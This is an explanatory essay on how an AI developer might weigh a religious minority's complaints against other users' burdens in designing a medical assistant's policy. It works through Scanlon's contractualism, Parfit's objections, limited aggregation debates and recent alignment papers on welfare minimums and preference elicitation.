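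Dividing the policy also changes who bears the additional deaths. Of the ten additional deaths expected under Policy B, 9.9 are among people who do not share the religious objection. Those patients could fairly object to dying for other people's convictions. Policy E causes only 0.1 more expected deaths than A, all among dissenters, who have chosen the riskier policy. The strongest ex post complaints remain tied, but nobody outside the minority faces a higher risk of death to accommodate it.

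*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* supports this approach where an AI system has little effect on outsiders. If people can't agree on shared norms in such cases, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it is "no great loss" for each to run a system suited to their own goals, since they give up only the gains from cooperating. But where one party's system substantially harms others, disagreement may lead to destructive conflict or let some operators benefit to other people's detriment. More generally, they favour many AI systems with norms suited to their different roles over a single system that optimises humanity's combined preferences.

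### When one person's policy affects another

Refusing treatment for a broken wrist mainly affects the patient, but refusing it for a contagious disease also endangers the people she meets. If a death counts as a burden of a million and being pressed to accept treatment counts as 30, a neighbour has a stronger complaint than the dissenter if pressing her would lower his risk of dying by more than 3 in 100,000. The developer could divide the policy again and press only contagious patients. That would spare most dissenters, but contagious ones would still bear the full burden of 30.

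If the assistant classifies a whole family by the parents' religion, a child whose parents refuse treatment for her receives a policy based on a conviction she may not hold and can't yet assess. The parents can complain about pressure, and perhaps about interference with how they bring up their child. But a 1 per cent risk of death gives the child a complaint of 10,000 on the same scale, and it is hard to see how theirs could match that. Teenagers are a harder case because they may hold or reject the faith themselves, and the assistant may not know whether the parent or the teenager is typing.

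Other services can't easily be divided because people share them. If a hospital has one intensive-care bed left, an assistant that ranks dissenters by one rule and their neighbours by another must still choose which patient gets it. A developer also can't always let users choose their own type. If only nurses may ask which doses are fatal, anyone can claim to be a nurse. Letting people choose works for Policy E because a patient who falsely claims to be a dissenter mainly affects herself.

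Separate versions also cost money, and testing a version for fewer people isn't proportionally cheaper. A version that costs $10 million a year would cost $1 per person for ten million dissenters, but $10,000 per person for 1,000. Small minorities, who most need protection from majority rule, are therefore the least likely to get their own system.

Some decisions have a single outcome for everyone and can't be undone. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can't withdraw them for the people who objected. Those people have to live with whatever others do with the model. One policy has to cover both them and everyone else, so their complaints still have to be compared.

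A choice can also become irreversible for one person. A dissenter might tell the assistant never to mention a treatment again, lose her faith years later, and then die without learning that the treatment could have saved her. The assistant could occasionally check whether she still held her view, but if it checked often, it would bring back some of the pressure she wanted to avoid.

### Recognising a minority without exposing it

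Policy E works only if the assistant knows who the dissenters are. If it wrongly presses a share q of them, each dissenter's expected burden is 0.1 + 30q, which stays below Policy B's strongest complaint of 1 as long as q is under 3 per cent. Ex post, though, even one wrongly pressed dissenter has a complaint of about 30. The errors may also be concentrated in a recognisable group. Dissenters in a country that persecutes their religion have good reason to answer the question falsely, so nearly all of them may end up under Policy A.

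A developer could infer people's types from their behaviour instead of asking. An and Du (2026) review methods for doing this in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*. Models often learn from people's choices between pairs of answers, and the usual training method combines those choices much like the *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by its average rank. An and Du warn that this can average out rare but important preferences. Other methods look for hidden types of user and learn a separate reward for each, which comes close to having the software draw up the list of standpoints.

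These methods also have trouble with small groups. Software limited to a few types will probably describe the population best by splitting the majority, since a group that makes up 1 per cent of the data barely affects the overall fit. An and Du also report research showing that simple choices between two answers may not contain enough information to separate the types. Developers may need richer feedback, such as a third possible response, or labels identifying each person's group, which a minority may not want to supply.

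An and Du call it an open problem to protect minority values without "unstable over-personalization or enabling targeted manipulation of subgroup models". Both dangers apply to the medical assistant. If it kept adapting to each user, a dissenter with a passing doubt about antibiotics might soon hear nothing in their favour, although her religion doesn't forbid them. And a seller of worthless remedies who managed to influence the dissenters' version would reach ten million people who had already said they refuse standard treatment.

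## Does it help to let numbers count among comparable burdens?

When a developer can't divide a policy, it has to weigh the dissenters' burdens against other people's. Under the strongest-complaint rule, the number of people who bear each burden doesn't matter. Many philosophers think numbers should count when the burdens on the two sides are close enough in strength, even though they would never let small nuisances add up to outweigh a death.

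### A day of agony and five years of life

*Justifiability to each person* (Parfit, 2003) introduced the choice between sparing one person a century of agony and sparing each of a million people a century less one day. The strongest-complaint rule favours the one person because of a single day in about 36,500. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that contractualists could accept this. Alternatively, they could say that a century less a day is just as objectionable as a full century, so the complaints are tied and the numbers can break the tie. A utilitarian will answer that a day of agony is just as bad for someone who has already suffered for decades. The second reply also has an implausible implication, because if one day less never weakened a complaint, a century of agony would be no more objectionable than a single day of it.

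Parfit makes a similar point with years of life. Jack and several other people are 25 and ill. Without treatment, Jack will die at 30 and the others at 70. Doctors can either give Jack 40 more years or give each of the others five more. Scanlon's view favours Jack however many others there are. Parfit finds this too extreme for very large numbers, but thinks it fairly plausible to favour Jack over twenty others or even more.

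In a second version, everyone will die at 30 without treatment. The doctors can let Jack alone live to 70, or let everyone, including Jack, live to 35. Under the individualist restriction, they should still choose Jack, even if there are a million others. Parfit calls this clearly false. He would give everyone the five years even if there were only six others, though this would add fewer years in total (35) than treating Jack alone (40). He prefers the shared treatment because it distributes the benefit more fairly among people who are equally badly off.

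This is why Parfit would both give priority to the worse off and drop the restriction. Each of the others could then reject a principle favouring Jack by citing their combined gain. Parfit (2017) argues that a thousand people who could each gain five years may reasonably reject a principle that instead gives one person twenty years. According to the Encyclopedia, Scanlon replied that contractualism without its restrictions would be much more demanding.

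Parfit's proposal could help the dissenters only if it gave their burdens far more weight than other people's. Twenty people with five more years each gain 100 years, so to favour Jack's 40 over theirs, we have to count each of his years more than two and a half times. For the total to favour Policy B over Policy A, each point of the dissenters' burden would have to count more than 3.3 times as much as a point of anyone else's, or more than 33 times as much if only one user in 1,000 were a dissenter. Jack gets his extra weight because he would die 40 years before the others, but a healthy dissenter has no such disadvantage. Priority for the worse off also sets no lower limit on the size of the burdens we may add up, so enough slight nuisances will always outweigh a small minority's burden.

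### Leaving out the weakest claims

*Limited aggregation* sets such a limit. Scanlon allowed for it in a 1998 passage quoted in Tomlin's *On Limited Aggregation* (2017). On this view, one harm may be less serious than another but still serious enough to be "relevant" to it, in which case the number of people on each side matters. Frances Kamm's Principle of Irrelevant Utilities excludes gains and losses that are too small to consider when other people have much more at stake. If a rescuer can either save one person's life, or save another person's life and also cure a third person's sore throat, the sore throat shouldn't break the tie.

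Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, turned the idea into an explicit rule. He wanted to explain why many people would save a large number from being permanently bedridden rather than save one from death, but would save the one rather than spare any number a very minor harm. A person's *claim* is stronger the more she would gain from help and the worse off she would otherwise be. The rule has three steps:

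1. Find the strongest claim on the opposing side.
2. Disregard any claim that is too weak compared with it.
3. Add up the remaining claims according to their strength, and choose the option that satisfies the greater total.

Philosophers call this the relevance view. Mann (2026) defends it in a doctoral thesis and describes it as a middle ground between aggregation and non-aggregation.

In a choice between Policies A and B, a complaint against one policy is a claim to the other. Let r be the smallest fraction of the strongest opposing complaint that a complaint must reach in order to count. Patients die under both policies, so the strongest opposing complaint is always 100:

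| Line r | Complaints that count | Total against A | Total against B | Rule chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 30 per cent | Deaths | 1,000 | 2,000 | A |
| Above 1 and up to 30 per cent | Deaths and pressure on dissenters | 300,001,000 | 2,000 | B |
| 1 per cent or less | All | 300,001,000 | 990,002,000 | A |

If a burden must be at least half as grave as death to count, only the deaths count, and A wins because ten people die under it instead of 20. If a quarter is enough, the dissenters' complaints of 30 also count, and B wins by a wide margin. The other users' complaints of 1 don't count in either case, so under limited aggregation trivial gains to a majority never outweigh a minority's serious burden. But limited aggregation keeps the dissenters' complaints from being outweighed by the additional deaths under B only if the threshold is low enough.

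A low line protects dissenters too much. With the line at a quarter, 34 dissenters outweigh the ten additional deaths under Policy B, and ten million would outweigh about three million deaths. Hardly anyone would accept that. As in the earlier case of users weighing risks to themselves, the problem is partly that a death counts as only 100. If a death counts as a million, a complaint of 30 is 0.003 per cent as strong. That is far below any line a defender of the view would draw, so only the deaths count and Policy A wins.

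Accidents can also change which complaints count. Suppose that Policy B's longer consultations put a burden of 10, not 1, on each of the other users, and that a complaint counts only if it is at least a quarter as strong as the strongest competing complaint. In the town of 1,000, nobody dies, and the dissenters' complaints of 30 are the strongest. The majority's complaints of 10 therefore count, and 990 of them outweigh the ten dissenters' complaints, so the dissenters lose. Among a billion users, somebody dies under each policy, so complaints of 10 no longer count, while the dissenters' complaints of 30 still do. The dissenters now win because of deaths unrelated to their disagreement.

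### Why draw the line there?

Voorhoeve (2017), *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize*, bases the line on sympathy, so that a claim counts if and only if we could sympathise with the person's wish to put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. We might sympathise with someone who wanted to keep the use of her legs even though a stranger would die as a result, but not if she only wanted relief from a headache. Voorhoeve thinks this respects the person with most at stake while taking each other person's point of view seriously.

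The sympathy test easily rules out a patient who would let a stranger die to shorten a consultation. The dissenter's case is harder because the answer again depends on how we describe her burden. If she wants the assistant to stop nagging her, it is hard to sympathise with her putting that ahead of someone's life. If the assistant is wearing down a commitment she has built her life around, many people could sympathise. But people who don't share her faith may find her wish harder to understand than a wish to keep the use of her legs. Their difficulty shouldn't matter if the test is what a well-informed person could sympathise with, but a developer would have to learn what such a person could sympathise with from actual people.

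*On the Moral Importance of Numbers* objects that Voorhoeve's argument relies on a particular reading of the non-aggregative approach, and that he doesn't acknowledge this. Hart (2024), in *Limited Aggregation’s Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, lists other grounds for the line. Kamm thinks it would be disrespectful to a dying person to take another person's lost finger into account. On a third view, the dying person's claim defeats any duty the lost finger would otherwise have created. These accounts explain why there should be a line somewhere, but a developer can't tell from them whether the dissenters are above or below it.

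Defenders might avoid a sharp line by letting a claim's weight fall gradually as the gap in strength widens. This would hardly help with ten million people on one side, because almost any weight above zero would have the same effect as full weight. The ten additional deaths under B count for 1,000 in total, and the dissenters' burdens for 300 million. The dissenters would therefore win if their complaints kept more than one 300,000th of their weight and the majority's complaints kept none.

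### Tomlin and Horton

Tomlin points out that the first step is ambiguous, because we could compare each claim with the strongest claim it competes against or with the strongest claim on either side. The difference doesn't matter when lives are at stake on both sides, but each reading gives strange results when lives are at stake on only one side.

Suppose a complaint counts only if it is at least one third as strong as the complaint it is compared with. Policy A would impose a burden of 30 on each of ten million dissenters, and Policy B would paralyse 1,000 patients, a burden of 80 each. The developer believes nobody would die under either policy. Complaints of 30 count against complaints of 80, so the dissenters' larger total wins and the developer chooses B. It then learns that A would also kill one patient. If we compare every complaint with the strongest on either side, the dissenters'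 complaints are now too weak to count, which leaves one death against A and 1,000 cases of paralysis against B. The developer should therefore switch to A because it has learned that A would kill someone.

In Tomlin's own version, a lifeboat crew is on its way to save 100 people from mild impairments when it hears that a dying person is with the 100. The crew's ethics adviser tells it to turn the boat around and save ten people from severe impairments instead. Tomlin thinks this advice violates the principle that adding a claim to a group can't make the group less worth saving.

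If we compare each claim only with its competitors, the boat doesn't turn around, but equal claims may count unequally. Suppose ten people facing severe impairments narrowly outweigh one dying person. One person with a mild impairment then joins the dying person, and a billion people with equally mild ones join the ten. The single mild claim counts because it competes only with severe and mild claims. The billion mild claims don't count because they compete with a death. The dying person's group may then outweigh the other, although the other has gained a billion times as many people.

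Critics of limited aggregation found it odd that adding a third group can reverse the choice between two others. Defenders had already replied that the third group may include someone whom it would be disrespectful to pass over. Tomlin thinks they can't give that reply in the lifeboat case, because turning the lifeboat around abandons the dying person. He examines two further ways of choosing the claim for comparison, finds counterexamples to both, and fears that no method can avoid all these problems. Mann's *The relevance view* replies to Tomlin and defends comparing claims with their competitors.

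The ambiguity affects narrow rules more than complete policies for a billion users. Somebody will almost certainly die under every complete policy, so the strongest complaint on each side is the same and both readings give the same answer.

Horton's *Always Aggregate* (2018) raised a problem that a death on each side wouldn't obviously remove. Hart explains it with two choices in a hospital. In the first, the hospital can save five patients from losing a limb or one patient from death, and limited aggregation favours the five if four lost limbs are as bad as a death. In the second, it can save 1,000 patients from losing a finger or 100 from paraplegia, and limited aggregation favours the 1,000. Suppose the hospital must now make both choices together, saving either everyone facing lost limbs and fingers or everyone facing death and paraplegia. Limited aggregation would favour the dying patient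 over the 1,000 if they were the only people involved. Adding 100 people facing paraplegia to her side and only five facing lost limbs to the other should strengthen her side, but if the hospital saves the patients facing lost limbs and fingers, these additions have reversed the result. If it instead saves the dying patient and the 100, it saves two groups that it would not have saved if it had made the choices separately.

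Hart accepts the second result. He shows that separate choices can also favor the opposite side, since the dying patient takes priority over the 1,000 fingers, and the 100 with paraplegia take priority over the five lost limbs. Whatever the hospital does with the merged wards, it contradicts one set of separate choices. He thinks this is no more mysterious than a football team winning when each of its players is weaker than his opposite number, because the claims affect one another's relevance. He explains the verdict by proposing that each claim first be matched with the relevant claim closest to it in strength. The hospital matches lost limbs with paraplegia, which leaves the death unmatched, so it saves the dying patient's side.

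Horton objects that the right choice could then depend on the length of your arms. If you can't reach two pairs of buttons at once, you should save the limbs and then the fingers, but with longer arms you could save the dying patient and the 100 at the same time. Hart answers that, regardless of your reach, the choices are separate if pressing one button leaves the other pair open, and a single choice otherwise.

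An AI developer can often decide whether to adopt rules separately, such as one for crises and one for routine consultations, or to offer them together in an all-or-nothing release. Limited aggregation may favour different people depending on which it does. Hart's test determines whether the developer faces one choice or two under a given arrangement, but not which arrangement it should create.

His matching method removes the odd result that accidental deaths protected the dissenters, but it also removes their protection. Suppose the other users bear burdens of 10 under Policy B and the threshold for relevance is a quarter. The closest relevant complaints to the dissenters' 30 are then those 10s, and there are enough of them to cancel every dissenter's complaint. Policy A then wins because fewer people die under it.

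### Minimums in alignment research

Some alignment researchers combine totals with protection for individuals in another way. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, maximise total welfare subject to a minimum for each person:

maximise w₁U₁ + … + w_N U_N, subject to U_n ≥ b_n for every person n.

Here w_n is the weight of person n's welfare, b_n is her minimum, and U_n is her expected welfare from the model's choices between pairs of answers, compared with choosing at random. The researchers assume that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of measurable features of the answers. They prove that if some model meets every minimum, a best such model exists (at least as a limit that models can approach), and that it also maximises an ordinary weighted total. Only people who would otherwise fall below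 their minimums get extra weight in that total. Raising the minimums can reduce total welfare but never increase it.

Wojtowicz and colleagues illustrated the method with data on people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. Maximising total welfare left some of the 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers worse off than random choice would have, and so did the standard training method. Setting minimums kept everyone at or above them but lowered average welfare, mostly because a few people's minimums were hard to meet. These results were calculated from fitted preferences, not observed in a deployed system. If the features used to fit those preferences leave out what a dissenter objects to, the model may still burden her even when it meets her calculated minimum.

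In Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), *Who Should We Listen to More?*, the problem comes earlier, when a developer decides whose preferences to record. Human feedback is expensive, so developers let AI models guess what many people would prefer, and the guesses are less accurate for some people than for others. Ding and colleagues choose which guesses to replace with human answers by maximising

w₁h(U₁ + ε) + … + w_N h(U_N + ε), where h(u) = u^ρ/ρ, or log u if ρ = 0.

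In this formula, U_i is one minus the average squared error in the record of person i's preferences, and ε is a small positive constant. If ρ is 1, only the weighted total matters. The further ρ falls below 1, the more the formula favors improvements for people whose preferences the record represents badly. The developer can also raise w_i for members of a chosen group.

Ding and colleagues prove that maximising the unweighted average can leave one group with almost no accurate representation even when the budget could have met every group's minimum. If the budget can meet all the minimums, some set of group weights produces an allocation that meets them. They tested the method on collections of role-played users, doubling the chosen group's weight and setting ρ to −5. Replacing the AI's guesses with true answers for 20 per cent of the comparisons closed 75 to 86 per cent of the average gap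 in predictive quality between models trained only on guesses and those trained only on true answers. But the users and their preferences were synthetic, and the "human" answers came from the existing dataset.

Even with a more accurate record of what the dissenters want, a developer may still choose Policy A because the majority's total is larger. But it could apply the same formula to each policy's effects on people. Suppose each user's level is 100 minus her expected burden, and ε is 0. With ρ at −5 and equal weights, A still narrowly wins. Doubling the dissenters' weight makes B win, but A would win again if that weight stayed doubled and there were half as many dissenters. However much priority a finite ρ gives to badly served people, the majority's nuisances never stop adding up.

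### When no policy meets every minimum

The guarantees about minimums hold only if some option can meet every minimum. For Wojtowicz and colleagues, a minimum of zero is always possible, because a model that picks answers at random gives everyone exactly zero. Zero is a poor minimum for medical advice, since a patient can die from a random answer.

Suppose the developer wants nobody to bear a burden above 50, measured by what actually happens. Somebody dies under each of A, B and C, so none of them meets this limit, and the developer has to give something up.

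The developer could lower everyone's minimum until at least one policy qualified. Wojtowicz and colleagues mention this option, which makes the worst-off person's result as good as possible and then maximises the total. For the medical assistant, this means accepting burdens of 100, so all three policies qualify and the developer chooses A, which has the smallest total burden. In this case, a rule intended to protect the worst-off person lets slight nuisances to the majority override the dissenters' complaints. If the developer discounts burdens by their probability, as Wojtowicz and colleagues do by using expected welfare, it chooses B instead.

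The developer could also keep its minimum and choose the policy that leaves the fewest people below it. If a burden above 50 puts someone below the minimum, ten people fall below it under A, 20 under B and 500 under C, so the developer chooses A. Lowering that limit to 20 also counts the dissenters, and the developer chooses B. Lowering it to 0.5 counts 990 million people under B, and the developer chooses A again. Changing the limit has the same effect here as moving the line in limited aggregation, so the developer still has to decide how a complaint of 30 compares with a death.

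A minimum for groups is easier to meet, and the method of Wojtowicz and colleagues allows one. If no large group may bear an average burden above 20, Policy A fails because the dissenters' average is 30. B and C pass because a few deaths barely affect a large group's average. Of the two, B has the lower total burden. This minimum protects the dissenters if the developer has listed them as a group, but the 20 patients who die under B have no minimum of their own.
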